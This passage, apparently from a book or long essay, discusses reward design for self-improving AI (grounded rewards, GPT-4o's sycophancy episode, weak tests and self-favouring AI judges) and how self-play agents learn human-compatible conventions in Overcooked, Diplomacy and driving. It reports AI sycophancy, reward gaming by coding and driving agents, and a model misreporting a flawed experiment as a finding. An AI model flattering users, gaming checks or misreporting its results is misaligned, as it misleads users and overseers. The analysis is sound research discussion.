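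Even a reward that nobody games can waste most of a search. Suppose a system generates $n$ candidates and keeps the one with the highest score. If quality and score both follow bell curves and have a correlation of $\rho$, the expected quality of the winner is

$$\mathbb{E}[\text{quality of the winner}] = \rho \, m_n$$

Here quality is measured in standard deviations above the average candidate, and $m_n$ is the expected top score among $n$ candidates, which is about 2.5 for 100 of them. With 100 candidates, a score that tracks quality perfectly gains 2.5, one with a correlation of 0.7 gains about 1.8, and one with a correlation of 0.3 gains 0.75. The system would need more than 100 million candidates to gain 1.8 with the 0.3 score. This is a mild case, because the errors are random and more search still helps. In Sims' experiment, the towers had the highest scores, so a longer search would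 have produced taller towers.

### Measured outcomes

One way to get a better score is to measure what happens in the world. Silver and Sutton (2025), in *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, contrast this with the usual way of training language models, in which a person judges whether an answer is good. They call that prejudgement, because the person decides before anyone has acted on the answer, and they argue that it limits what a system can discover. An expert who reads a cake recipe prejudges it, while someone who eats the cake can report how it tasted. They count that report as a grounded reward, along with instrument readings, because it measures a consequence.

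Their list of possible signals includes exam results, energy consumption, crop yields, profit and pain. None of these alone would make a good reward for a general assistant, so they sketch a way to choose among them. A neural network takes the system's interactions with the user and its environment as input and outputs a single number as the reward. That number might combine heart rate, hours of sleep and steps taken for a user who wants to get fitter, or it might be exam results for a user who wants to learn Spanish. The user can also report how satisfied they are, and these reports adjust the network.

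This gives two levels of learning, one inside the other:

$$\max_{\phi}\; U(\pi_\phi) \qquad \text{where} \qquad \pi_\phi = \arg\max_{\pi}\, J_{\phi}(\pi)$$

On the inner level, the policy $\pi$ learns to maximize reward from the current reward network, whose parameters are $\phi$. On the outer level, the software changes $\phi$ to raise $U$, the user's satisfaction with the resulting policy. The inner level can use far more data than the outer level. A fitness tracker that logs a pulse every minute produces 43,200 readings in a 30-day month, while a user might rate the assistant four times. Silver and Sutton therefore expect a small amount of human data to direct a large amount of autonomous learning.

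An obvious objection is that a system can game a real measurement too. To test the proposal against it, suppose the reward network responds to "improve my fitness" by giving 1 point for each beat per minute off the resting heart rate, 2 for each extra hour of sleep and 0.5 for each extra 1,000 steps a day. The assistant compares three pieces of advice (with invented effects):

| Advice | Resting heart rate | Sleep | Daily steps | Reward |
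|---|---|---|---|---|
| Follow a running programme | −5 | +0.5 hours | +3,000 | 7.5 |
| Put the step counter on the dog | 0 | 0 | +16,000 | 8.0 |
| Take beta blockers | −12 | 0 | −1,000 | **11.5** |

The running programme comes last, although it is the only advice that makes the user fitter. With the step counter on the dog, the steps are real but aren't the user's, which a better sensor would detect. Beta blockers are heart drugs that slow the pulse. They don't make a healthy person fitter and can make exercise harder, but a better sensor wouldn't detect this problem because the heart-rate reading is already accurate.

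The outer level can also catch the dog. The user complains, the network cuts the weight on steps to 0.1, and the three rewards become 6.3, 1.6 and 11.9. The drug now leads by more than before. A user who watches their pulse fall week after week may be delighted, and reporting that satisfaction would strengthen the wrong reward. The network needs other evidence, such as a slower time over two kilometres or a remark about getting out of breath on the stairs. Silver and Sutton's design can use such evidence because the network takes in conversations as well as sensor readings. This is an advantage over a fixed formula, but only if the evidence reaches the network and the user cares about it.

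Silver and Sutton acknowledge the problem. They compare the outer level to the way people change the goals they set each other when they see someone gaming them, and say that it does not guarantee perfect alignment. They argue that repeated correction could still stop a system that pursues the wrong goal before it does great damage. This seems plausible for harm that people notice quickly and can undo, but it is less reassuring for slow harm. For example, a Spanish tutor that drills past papers may raise its pupil's marks for years before anyone notices that the pupil can't hold a conversation.

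Their example of a science agent is weaker in another way, because the reward they suggest for finding a stronger material combines measurements from a materials simulator, which has its own reality gap. Lehman and colleagues report that William Punch and physicists searched for low-energy arrangements of carbon atoms, using the physicists' well-tested model of the forces between atoms. The search put all the atoms at the same point in space. After the physicists ruled that out, the search found a result that broke another physical law, and the physicists ended the collaboration. Testing a real sample in a machine would have avoided this kind of gaming, because a real sample can't break the laws of physics.

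Real tests take much longer than simulated ones. A simulator can score thousands of candidates while a laboratory prepares one sample, and a new drug needs trials that last for years. Silver and Sutton see a safety benefit in this delay, since waiting for results may slow down AI systems that improve themselves. The delay also gives developers a strong reason to use simulated measurements or people's immediate reactions instead.

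### People's reactions

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished rolling out an update to GPT-4o, the model then used in ChatGPT. The new version flattered people, confirmed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI began to withdraw it three days later. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) is OpenAI's own account of what went wrong.

OpenAI trains its models on several rewards at once, for qualities such as correctness, helpfulness and safety, and the weight of each affects the result. The update added a reward based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons users can click after an answer. It also made several other changes, including changes to memory and the use of fresher data. Each change looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened the main reward, which had been limiting sycophancy.

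A small change in the reward weights can have this effect. Suppose a candid answer scores 0.8 on the main reward and 0.5 on user reactions, while a flattering one scores 0.6 and 0.8. If reactions make up 35% of the total, the candid answer wins by 0.695 to 0.67. If they make up 45%, the flattering answer wins by 0.69 to 0.665. Above 40%, training favours flattery wherever the scores look like this.

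OpenAI's checks before release didn't stop the update. Its standard evaluations generally looked good, and the small number of users in a trial seemed to like the new version. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off. OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy, so it had to choose between the testers' impressions and the users' approval. It relied on the users' approval, which it now says was the wrong call.

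The trial was a poor check on the new reward because it relied on similar data. It measured clicks on the same buttons, users' preferences between answers, and how they used the model. If people click thumbs-up for flattery in training, they will probably do so in a trial too. The expert testers provided a useful separate check because they judged whether the model behaved as OpenAI's written principles said it should.

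In most other respects, this reward was very well grounded. The data came from real people using the product that OpenAI was trying to improve, so it covered the right tasks at the right frequencies. The problem was that users can click thumbs-up before they have acted on an answer, which often makes the click a form of prejudgement by Silver and Sutton's standard. Someone who asks whether to give up a job and open a café may give the model's encouragement a thumbs-up that evening, and find out a year later whether the advice was any good. OpenAI similarly said in its first statement, quoted in the forum post *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

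Ryan Lowe, a former OpenAI researcher quoted in *GPT 4o sycophancy post mortem*, thinks that including thumbs-up data at all is risky, because nobody understands all the ways it can go wrong. OpenAI still considers the feedback useful, since a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong. Keeping only the thumbs-down data wouldn't fully solve the problem, because people also click thumbs-down when a correct answer annoys them.

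OpenAI responded mostly by changing how it decides on releases. It promised to test for sycophancy and to treat problems with a model's behaviour as a reason to block a launch, even if the only evidence is testers' impressions and the trials look good. This gives a few careful human judgements more weight relative to many quick ones. The careful judgements each take more effort, and they depend on the testers' own idea of good behaviour. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* notes that 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week and that no single default personality could suit them all.

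### Program tests and proofs

A formal checker is a verifier that applies exact rules, so flattery doesn't affect its verdict. The two main kinds are program tests, which run a piece of code and compare its output with the expected output, and proof checkers such as Lean, a language for writing mathematical arguments so that a computer can check every step.

Checkers also make training data very easy to produce. Silver and Sutton give the example of AlphaProof, a Google DeepMind system that was the first program to achieve a medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school pupils. It started with about 100,000 formal proofs that people had written over many years, then generated 100 million more by reinforcement learning with a proof checker.

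Passing a test guarantees only that the program gave the right output on the inputs tested. A program that fails on one input in 10,000 has a 99% chance of passing 100 random tests. Searching through many programs makes this problem worse. Suppose one candidate in 10,000 is correct, and one in 1,000 of the others happens to pass. About ten wrong programs will pass for every correct one, and a system that trains on whatever passes will mostly learn to pass the tests rather than to write correct programs.

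Even so, tests can be a good enough reward to produce general skill. *Darwin Godel Machine* (2025) describes a system of coding agents that rewrite their own code. The system keeps an archive of agents, picks one to produce a modified version of itself, and scores the result by the share of programming tasks it solves. After 80 rounds, the best agent's score on SWE-bench, a collection of real software faults, had risen from 20% to 50%. That agent also solved 28.9% of the tasks in Polyglot, a benchmark that wasn't used in its evolution, compared with 14.2% for the original agent. An agent that evolved on Polyglot improved less on SWE-bench, from 20% to 24.5%. This transfer suggests that the gains didn't come only from tricks specific to one set of tests. In a separate experiment, however, the system produced an agent that scored well by defeating the measure instead of doing what the measure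 was meant to reward.

A proof gives a much stronger guarantee, because it covers every possible input. If Lean accepts a proof, the theorem follows from the stated assumptions, whoever or whatever wrote it. But a proof can't correct a badly chosen theorem. The tests that GenProg satisfied with an empty list checked the first of these two requirements for a sorting program $f$, while the researchers wanted the second:

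$$\text{for every list } x:\quad f(x) \text{ is in order}$$

$$\text{for every list } x:\quad f(x) \text{ is in order and contains exactly the items of } x$$

A program that always returns an empty list meets the first requirement, and Lean would accept a proof that it does. A proof would have removed the risk from untested inputs, but the actual mistake would have remained.

Similar mistakes can occur in mathematics, where someone has to translate each problem into formal language. In Lean, for instance, subtracting 5 from 3 gives 0 if both are natural numbers, because natural numbers can't be negative. A translator who forgets this may write a theorem that doesn't match the original problem. A statement can also be true only because nothing meets its conditions. "Every even prime greater than 2 is a perfect square" has a short, valid proof because no such primes exist.

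A checker also does not measure whether a result is worth having. It accepts a proof that 7,351 + 1 = 7,352 as readily as a proof of a famous conjecture, so a system rewarded for any new theorem could keep earning rewards for ever by proving trivial sums. Bailey and colleagues' question-setter drifted in a similar way until they tied it to existing problems. A checker is enough for problems set by people, such as those at the Olympiad, because people have already decided that they are worth solving, but a system that chooses its own problems needs another source for that judgement.

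### AI models as judges

Much of the work that people value, such as a clear chart or a promising hypothesis, has no exact checker, and asking people to rate it is slow. *Contemporary AI lacks the imagination to diverge or negate in science* (Evans, 2026) describes the largest study so far of how scientists rate AI-generated research ideas. The study invited the scientists who wrote 121,640 recent preprints to judge ideas that language models had derived from their papers, and 6,749 scientists returned 25,139 sets of ratings. Developers often use a language model as the judge instead, because it could produce that many ratings without recruiting anyone.

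Such judges' ratings can be poor substitutes for people's. Evans found that AI judges, including the best models available, agreed only weakly with the scientists. Showing the judges related literature or telling them to act as a scientist barely helped. If the correlation were around 0.3, using such a judge to pick the best of 100 ideas would give less than a third of the benefit of using a perfectly accurate one.

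AI judges also tend to favour their own work. *AI self preferencing in algorithmic hiring* found in a large controlled experiment that language models consistently preferred résumés they had written to those written by people or other models, even when the researchers controlled for content quality.

A model may prefer its own answer because that answer is better, not because the model is biased. *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves* (2025) notes that earlier studies mostly used open-ended tasks such as conversation and summaries, where it is hard to tell which answer is better, and uses tasks with known answers instead. Even with known answers, a model that gets a hard question wrong may approve its own wrong answer because it can't solve the problem. In that case it should be equally likely to approve the same mistake by another model, so a fair test has to compare how often it approves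 each.

A study of 20 models by Jinming Yang and colleagues found that greater capability did not reduce self-preference and could make it worse, according to Tech Times' *When AI Grades AI* (2026).

How a judge's bias toward its own style affects training depends on what it compares. If all the candidates come from the same model and get the same bonus, their order stays the same and the bias does no harm. If some get a larger bonus because they are more typical of the model, training will favour typical examples over better ones. Now suppose the judge selects from a mixture of human and generated examples and adds 1.5 to the score of anything in its own style. A generated example that deserves a 7 would get 8.5 and beat a human-written one that deserves an 8. A filter like this would gradually remove the outside data that protects a self-trained model from collapse.

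Models can also misjudge their own experiments. Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI, has tested models on tasks from its own work. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that none of six recent models met the standard Epoch expects of its employees. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) summarises an earlier round of tests, in which GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot study of other AI models. It allowed them so little text that 22% of the runs couldn't return an answer, then presented these failures as a key finding about what the models could do. A self-improving research system that judged its own results this way might earn a reward for the flaw in its set-up, and would have little reason to correct it.

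One remedy is to train the judge on people's ratings. Evans reports that a reward model with 14 billion parameters, trained on the scientists' ratings, beat the best general models by up to 27% and came close to the level at which human peer reviewers agree with one another. The right human data let a fairly small model judge research ideas better than much more capable models. The 25,139 sets of ratings were expensive to collect, but the trained judge can score any number of further ideas.

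Such a judge will also learn the raters' biases. The scientists gave higher ratings to ideas that resembled their own, and cared more about whether an idea was likely to be true than whether it was new. Social scientists were more willing to take risks than life scientists, so a judge trained on one group might not suit the other. These faults are minor in a system that checks routine proposals, but a system built to discover new ideas would learn to avoid the ones that scientists find strange. Experiments could correct this bias, but only for the ideas that someone chose to test.

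## Training systems to act in ways people can work with

Even an accurate reward can leave much of a system's behaviour undetermined. When two warehouse robots meet head-on in a narrow aisle, both can keep left or both can keep right, and the boxes arrive equally fast either way. Keeping to one side is a convention, a practice that works only because everyone involved follows it. Robots that train with copies of themselves will settle on one side or the other. If the staff keep to the other side, the robots will repeatedly block them, even though they never block each other.

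### Why self-play works better for rivals than for partners

Self-play has a strong guarantee in two-player zero-sum games, where whatever one player wins the other loses. With enough computing power, a suitable self-play algorithm finds the policy with the best worst case:

$$\pi^* = \arg\max_{\pi}\,\min_{\sigma}\; u(\pi,\sigma)$$

Here $u(\pi,\sigma)$ is the average result of policy $\pi$ against an opponent who plays $\sigma$. In a balanced game, this policy at least breaks even on average against every opponent, including people it has never played.

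*On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination* (Carroll, Shah and colleagues, 2019) shows that unexpected human behavior can help a program in a competitive game but hurt it in a cooperative one. In the competitive example, the program takes a branch that guarantees it 3 points, and gets 7 because its human opponent blunders. In the cooperative example, it heads for a branch worth 8 points to both players, but the human takes an unexpected turn and both get 1, the worst possible outcome. A human partner who makes no mistake but follows a different, equally good plan does just as much damage.

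*Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues, 2022) points out that more computing power doesn't restore the guarantee. There may be many ways to cooperate, and people use only a few of them. In the cooperative card game Hanabi, for example, players see everyone's cards except their own and give each other a limited number of hints. Carroll and colleagues cite agents that learned to use the hint "red" or "yellow" to mean that the newest card was safe to play, which no human partner would guess.

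### Cooking with a stranger

Carroll and colleagues measured the problem in a simplified version of the video game Overcooked. Two cooks share a kitchen, put three onions in a pot, wait for the soup to cook, put it in a dish and serve it. Each delivery earns both cooks 20 points. The researchers built five kitchens, including a cramped one where the cooks easily collide and one where neither cook can finish a soup alone.

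They recorded pairs of people in each kitchen, kept 12 to 17 games per kitchen, and split them in half. They used one half to train a network to imitate a human player, and the other to train a second imitator, which stood in for a human partner during the tests. They then compared agents trained by self-play, agents trained in a population of three that practised with one another, and agents trained by reinforcement learning with the first imitator as their partner.

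Self-play agents scored very well with copies of themselves, but with the stand-in human they struggled to match the first imitator, which was trained only to copy people's moves. The agents that had practised with a human model did much better. The stand-in's clumsiness explains only part of the self-play agents' drop in score, because an agent trained directly with the stand-in also scored far higher with it than they did.

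Sixty people recruited online then played all five kitchens, each person with one kind of agent. The agents trained with a human model scored highest in three kitchens and roughly tied with the best alternative in the other two. Their overall lead over self-play was significant (p = 0.01) but smaller than in simulation. The researchers left 41 games out of this analysis, including many in which people mostly watched the agent or got in its way. With these games included, the lead narrowly missed significance (p = 0.06). Leaving them out makes sense in a study of cooperation, but people will also get in a real robot's way to see what it does.

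Some of the failures clearly happened because the agents and people followed different conventions. In a kitchen with two pots, the self-play agents had learned to use only the top one, and waited for soup from it while their human partner filled the bottom one. In a ring-shaped kitchen, they usually acted as if traffic would flow one way, and kept colliding with their partner until the person gave way. Carroll and colleagues suspect that the gap was smaller with real people because people learned the agents' habits, which the stand-in couldn't do.

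A model of human behaviour has to be fairly accurate to help, though. When a planning program relied on the first imitator's predictions but played with the second, it got stuck in loops. Imitators also behave erratically, so the main result might arise because practising with one teaches an agent to cope with surprises of any kind, human or not. Carroll and colleagues thought this unlikely but couldn't rule it out.

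### Pulling a policy towards human play

The agents in Overcooked learned to respond to a model of a person. Another remedy pulls the agent's own behaviour towards such a model, which then serves as the anchor policy. This needs a measure of how far apart two policies are, and the usual choice is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \tau) = \sum_a \pi(a)\,\log\frac{\pi(a)}{\tau(a)}$$

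Suppose two observers watch a player who follows policy $\pi$. One knows the policy, while the other expects the player to follow $\tau$. The KL divergence is how much more surprised the second observer is, on average. It is zero if the policies are the same, and infinite if the player ever does something the second observer thought impossible.

If $\tau$ is the anchor and $Q(a)$ is the value of action $a$ (the total reward the agent expects if it takes that action), the agent maximises

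$$\sum_a \pi(a)\,Q(a) \;-\; \lambda\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \tau)$$

where $\lambda$ sets the strength of the pull. Setting the derivative to zero, with the probabilities constrained to add up to 1, makes $\log \pi(a) - \log \tau(a)$ equal to $Q(a)/\lambda$ plus a constant. The best policy is therefore

$$\pi(a) \;\propto\; \tau(a)\,\exp\!\left(\frac{Q(a)}{\lambda}\right)$$

Suppose 70% of people would take a first action worth 1 point, and 30% would take a second action worth 2. The agent's choice then depends on $\lambda$ as follows:

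| Strength of the pull, $\lambda$ | Chance of the second action |
|---|---|
| No limit (pure imitation) | 30% |
| 5 | 34% |
| 1 | 54% |
| 0.2 | 98% |
| 0 (reward only) | 100% |

If both actions were equally valuable, the exponential terms would cancel and the agent would copy the human 70/30 split at any $\lambda$ above zero. So the anchor has the most influence when actions earn equal reward, which is where conventions arise.

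In self-play, a weak pull toward human behavior may not be enough, because the value of an action depends on what the system's copies do. Suppose 95% of people keep right in the warehouse aisle, and a robot gets 1 point for getting past another and 0 if they block each other. If a group of robots has already settled on keeping left, then at $\lambda = 0.1$ each robot still keeps left 99.9% of the time, because the others do. At $\lambda = 0.2$, repeated updates switch them all to keeping right. The anchor also has to stay fixed. *Human-AI Coordination via Human-Regularized Search and Learning* (2022) used the same human model throughout training to prevent the policy from drifting away from human conventions.

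Keeping an agent close to human play doesn't have to make it weaker. Jacob, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search*, added look-ahead search to programs that imitate human players, while keeping the search close to the imitator's choices. This raised the share of moves predicted correctly from 53.2% to 54.3% for chess players rated around 1900, and from 57.8% to 58.5% for Go professionals. With suitable settings, the combined program also won more than 85% of its games against the plain imitator. Prediction probably improved because good players think ahead, so a program that searches ahead resembles them more closely than one that only copies their moves.

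### Diplomacy with and without human data

The board game Diplomacy can show whether an anchor makes a system a better partner, because it involves cooperation, unlike chess and Go. Seven players compete for 34 supply centres on a map of Europe and write their orders simultaneously. A unit can support another player's attack only if the two orders match exactly, so allies need the same plan. In the "no-press" version, players can't talk and have to infer each other's plans from the moves. Seven equally good players would average one seventh of the points, or 14.3%.

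Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *No-Press Diplomacy from Scratch*, trained an agent called DORA entirely by self-play. In a two-player variant, where there is nobody to ally with, it scored 87% over 26 games against top human players, or 78% after a correction for luck. In the full game, one DORA among six copies of SearchBot, a program built on records of human games, scored 11%. A single SearchBot among six DORAs scored 1.1%, so DORA played well with copies of itself and was not simply weak.

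The strongest evidence that conventions were responsible is that DORA couldn't work with a second DORA trained in the same way from a different random start. A single copy of one version scored 7.5% among six copies of the other, and 3.2% when the roles were reversed.

Jacob and colleagues used human data by applying the anchor rule to each turn's planning, a method they called piKL. With $\lambda = 0.1$, their agent predicted human orders about as well as pure imitation did and scored 1.4 times as much against six imitators. With a weaker anchor, $\lambda = 0.001$, it scored higher and predicted people better than the same search with no anchor. Stronger anchors made its play more humanlike but lowered its score somewhat.

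The next agent, Diplodocus, combined the anchor with self-play. It models the other players as a mixture of types, some who stick closely to typical human play (a high $\lambda$) and some who depart from it whenever another move would work better (a low $\lambda$). Diplodocus itself plays with a low $\lambda$, so it can account for its allies' human habits without having to copy human mistakes.

Bakhtin and colleagues tested it in a tournament of 200 games with 62 people, from beginners to experts. Each game had one agent and six people, who knew that an agent was present but not which player it was. The researchers paid the participants by the hour to discourage collusion. Four agents played 50 games each. The table also includes Cicero, a later agent that played the full game with negotiation.

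| Agent | Human data in training | Other players | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| DORA | None | Six SearchBots | 11% |
| DORA | None | Six people | 13% |
| BRBot | Practised against human imitators | Six people | 23% |
| Diplodocus-Low | Anchor | Six people | 26% |
| Diplodocus-High | Anchor, with a stronger pull | Six people | 27% |
| Cicero | Anchor and human conversations | Six people, who could talk | 25.8% |

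The two versions of Diplodocus ranked first and third among the 43 participants who played at least five games, and DORA ranked 32nd. Three expert players who reviewed the games without knowing which agent was which all picked a version of Diplodocus as the strongest and as the one they would most like to cooperate with. DORA's 13% has a standard error of 3 points, so DORA may have been about as good as the average participant. Training without human data could produce an agent that beat top players one-on-one, but only an ordinary one at the full table.

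The tournament scores each have a standard error of 4 points, which is too large to show whether Diplodocus is better than BRBot. The difference was clearer in games among a mixed pool of programs, where the two versions of Diplodocus scored 28% and 29% and BRBot scored 18%. The same games showed that starting from human data isn't enough. An agent that began with networks trained on human games and then learned by self-play with no anchor scored 15%, barely better than DORA's 13%. Its play had become less human as training went on.

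Bakhtin, Brown and colleagues, in *Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy*, then added conversation. They had records of about 125,000 online games, including 12.9 million messages. Cicero works roughly like this:

1. A network trained on the records predicts what each player is likely to do, given the board and the conversation so far. These predictions are the anchor policies.
2. A planning program adjusts them with piKL, since people also tend to do what benefits them.
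3. Cicero picks a good reply to the predicted orders, again with a slight pull towards human play.
4. A language model trained on human messages writes to the other players in line with the planned orders, and filters remove messages that are nonsensical or would damage the plan.

The second step keeps Cicero from planning as if every message it receives were true. In one position, England offers to withdraw if Cicero moves its armies away from the coast. The conversation makes the withdrawal more likely, but moving the armies would leave Cicero so exposed that it keeps them where they are.

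Cicero played 40 games in an online league in 2022. It scored more than twice the 12.4% average of its 82 opponents and ranked in the top 10% of participants who had played more than one game. The players weren't told during these games that one of them was an AI, and none of their messages suggested that anyone had realised. Each negotiation lasted only five minutes, which probably helped to hide Cicero's occasional contradictions.

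### Varied partners

Some researchers have tried to make agents good partners without any human data. In 2021, DJ Strouse and colleagues proposed fictitious co-play (FCP). They trained several self-play agents from different random starts, saved copies of each from early, middle and late in its training, and then trained a new agent to cooperate with all of them. Agents from different starts develop different conventions, and the half-trained copies are clumsy partners. When playing Overcooked with people, the new agent outscored one trained with a human imitator, as in Carroll and colleagues' method. At least for this game, the result makes it look much more plausible that much of the benefit of a human model can come from practice with an unpredictable partner, an explanation Carroll and colleagues had doubted.

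But a pool like this contains only partners who want the highest score. *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* (2023) introduced kitchens with both tomatoes and onions, and a person who preferred to cook tomatoes. The FCP agent ignored what the person was doing and added onions, which produced worthless mixed soups. The paper proposes that agents practise with simulated partners who have hidden preferences. Designers don't need records of actual people for this, but they do have to think of the right kinds of preference.

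Other researchers have looked for better forms of variety. *Diverse Conventions for Human-AI Collaboration* (2023) describes CoMeDi, which searches for conventions that differ from one another. In a test with 25 people in the ring-shaped kitchen, it was the only one of four agents to beat the average score people got with an expert human partner. The margin was barely significant (p = 0.045), and the test used only one kitchen. The participants followed several conventions, so a model of the average person might have suited few of them. *Shaping Zero-Shot Coordination via State Blocking* (2026) reports good results with 40 people for an agent trained with varied and deliberately imperfect partners. Scores with people were generally lower than scores with other agents.

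Varying the training environment may also help. Carroll and colleagues trained a separate agent for each kitchen, and wondered whether one agent trained on many kitchens would learn habits general enough to work with people. Zhang and Liang (2026), in *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination*, note that recent self-play agents trained in many environments do cope better with new people and new environments. Their own method varies both the partners and the environment, and did better than the methods they compared it with.

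### Actions without hidden meanings

Hengyuan Hu and colleagues took a different approach in off-belief learning, also from 2021. They tried to prevent secret conventions from forming at all. In ordinary self-play, an agent that receives a hint asks what its partner's policy must have seen to give that hint, and this is how "red" can come to mean "play your newest card". In off-belief learning, the agent interprets past actions as if they came from a fixed, known policy $\pi_0$, such as one that acts at random, while it assumes good play from now on. After a hint $h$, its belief about its cards $c$ is

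$$P(c \mid h) \;\propto\; P(c)\;\pi_0(h \mid c)$$

Suppose the newest card is safe to play 30% of the time, whatever its colour. Under the secret convention, hearing "red" would raise that probability to nearly 100%. If $\pi_0$ picks its hints at random, "red" is equally likely whether or not the card is safe, so the belief stays at 30% and the hint reveals only which cards are red. The partner then gains nothing by using the hint as a code, so no code develops.

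Separate training runs therefore end up with nearly the same policy, which solves the problem that the two DORAs had. The method can also be repeated, with the resulting policy as the new $\pi_0$, so that agents work out what a sensible player would mean by a hint. In Hanabi, the agents played well with each other and with a program that imitates human players. But the method removes arbitrary meanings even when people use them, so the agents don't learn local customs and can't take advantage of them. In 2022, Bakhtin and colleagues judged that off-belief learning and training with varied partners had shown some success in simplified settings, but that nobody had shown them to be competitive with people in large cooperative ones.

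### Driving among people

In a much larger test, Marco Cusumano-Towner and colleagues trained GIGAFLOW, a 2025 driving system, on 1.6 billion kilometres of simulated self-play with no human driving data. It beat earlier systems on three benchmarks, including one with recorded human traffic, and averaged 17.5 years of simulated driving between incidents. These results are the best evidence that scale and variety in training can produce behaviour compatible with people's in a practical task.

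However, GIGAFLOW didn't learn how to behave around other drivers entirely by itself. Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues (2026), in *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data*, point out that its designers had to tune nine reward terms and randomise several features of the simulation. Much of what drivers expect of each other is written in traffic law, so designers can reward it directly, but they have to get the details right. *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving* (2026) describes an attempt to build on GIGAFLOW's ideas for the streets of Tartu, Estonia. The cars almost always turned from the correct lane and got through test junctions without collisions. But they also gamed the reward at traffic-light stop lines, ignored stop signs, and relied too heavily on other cars to cooperate, which is natural for a system whose other drivers were all copies of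 itself.

Simulators may also need to model pedestrians and cyclists more carefully. According to *SHRED* (2026), GIGAFLOW's simulated pedestrians and cyclists move by the same equations as its cars. SHRED, which also trains without human demonstrations, gives each group its own way of moving, rewards and goals.

Cornelisse and colleagues used human data instead of elaborate rewards. Their cars earned 1 point for reaching a destination, lost 1 for a collision or for leaving the road, and got nothing otherwise. The researchers trained an anchor on a small amount of recorded human driving and pulled the policy towards it during 20 billion steps of self-play, equivalent to about 63 years of driving. They used the KL divergence in the other direction, $D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\tau \,\|\, \pi)$, which mainly penalises a policy for giving low probability to things people do. Jacob and colleagues had found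 that the exact form of the pull mattered less than having some reasonable pull. Cornelisse and colleagues then placed each policy in 10,000 new scenes in which every other road user followed a recorded human path.

| Training | Human driving | All collisions | At-fault collisions | Left the road |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-play alone | None | 2.7% | 2.1% | 0.6% |
| Anchored self-play | 10 minutes | 3.9% | 1.4% | 1.4% |
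| Anchored self-play | 30 minutes | 2.0% | 0.7% | 1.4% |
| Anchored self-play | 3 hours | 1.6% | 0.6% | 1.2% |
| Anchored self-play | 30 hours | 1.4% | 0.8% | 1.1% |
| Imitation (SMART) | 52 days | 4.4% | 1.6% | 1.1% |

Anchoring the policy to half an hour of human driving cut at-fault collisions by two thirds, and more data made little further difference. The remaining crashes were also milder. About 23% of the unanchored policy's at-fault collisions involved a change of speed above 15 miles per hour, where the risk of serious injury rises sharply, compared with 2% for the anchored policy. But the anchored cars left the road about twice as often as the unanchored ones. If road departures and at-fault collisions are weighted equally, as they were in the reward, the half-hour anchor reduced their combined rate only from 2.7% to 2.1%.

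Some of the improvement probably comes from driving more slowly. The reward favours early arrival because later points count for less, and the unanchored cars finished in 3.8 seconds on average, compared with 6.4 for the anchored ones. A designer could slow the unanchored cars down without any human data. But the anchor also roughly halved the average sideways distance from the human driver's path, from 2.4 metres to 1.3.

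The figure of 30 minutes also leaves out some of the human data. For all these policies, including "self-play alone", the simulator took its maps and every road user's starting position and destination from Waymo's recordings of real traffic. The comparison is therefore a fair test of the anchor, since it isolates the effect of grounding the behaviour. But anyone starting from nothing would need more than half an hour of data.

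Recorded road users can't react, so the test penalizes a car that relies on others to brake, even where a real driver would have braked. The test also can't show whether a real driver would misread what the car is about to do. On the 200 hardest scenes, the anchored policies' at-fault rate rose to between 2.1% and 2.8%. None of these policies has driven on a real road.

It isn't clear how well an anchor has to imitate people. *SPACeR* (2025) used a large model trained on the full Waymo dataset, but the model ran so slowly that it limited self-play to a billion steps. Cornelisse and colleagues' small anchors drove much worse than the policies they guided, which suggests that an anchor can supply useful habits without driving well. Anchors may also not need data from every place. *Learning to Drive in New Cities Without Human Demonstrations* (2026) adapts a driving policy through self-play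 on a map of the new city. The policy can learn the shape of the city's junctions this way, but probably not customs that aren't on the map, such as how long local drivers wait before they pull out.

### When variety or a rule is enough

Rules are enough when they fully determine what a good partner or opponent does. The best-worst-case rule covers two-player zero-sum games, and traffic law covers the side of the road. Variety can cover conventions that nobody has written down, provided there are few of them. Suppose a task has $k$ equally good conventions, and each of $n$ training partners has settled on one at random. The chance that at least one partner uses the same convention as the local people is

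$$1 - \left(1 - \frac{1}{k}\right)^{n}$$

If a system trains with ten partners that each pick a convention at random, the chance that at least one picks the convention people use is 99.9% when there are two to choose from, but only 1% when there are a thousand. Overcooked is close to the two-convention case, because players move around the ring-shaped kitchen either clockwise or counterclockwise. In Diplomacy, a single unit has 26 possible orders on average, and allies have to coordinate several units at once. With language, the chance that any partner would happen to use English is effectively zero.

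An agent that has practised with a convention also needs time to recognise it. A cook who bumps into someone can back off and try the other way round, but a car approaching a junction may get only one try, so it needs a rule or an anchor even if there are just two possibilities. Practising with more reward-seeking partners also won't prepare an agent for a person who wants something else, as with the tomatoes. Preparing for that person takes data about people, or a designer's good guess.

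A system that starts with human conventions can sometimes keep them through a short period of self-play. In the fully cooperative version of Liao and colleagues' bargaining game, ten rounds of self-play raised a language model's score with people from 4.6 to a peak of 11.6, with no anchor and no human bargaining data. The model already knew English but needed to learn the game. However, its score began to fall before the tenth round, and the final model reached agreement in 91% of games with a copy of itself but only 64% with people, partly because of human errors. Self-play failed in the strictly competitive version, even though theory favours it there. The model fitted its play to its copy and didn't improve against GPT-4. The theoretical guarantee applies to algorithms that find the policy with the best worst case, and a few rounds of training a model to copy its own better games may not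 find that policy.

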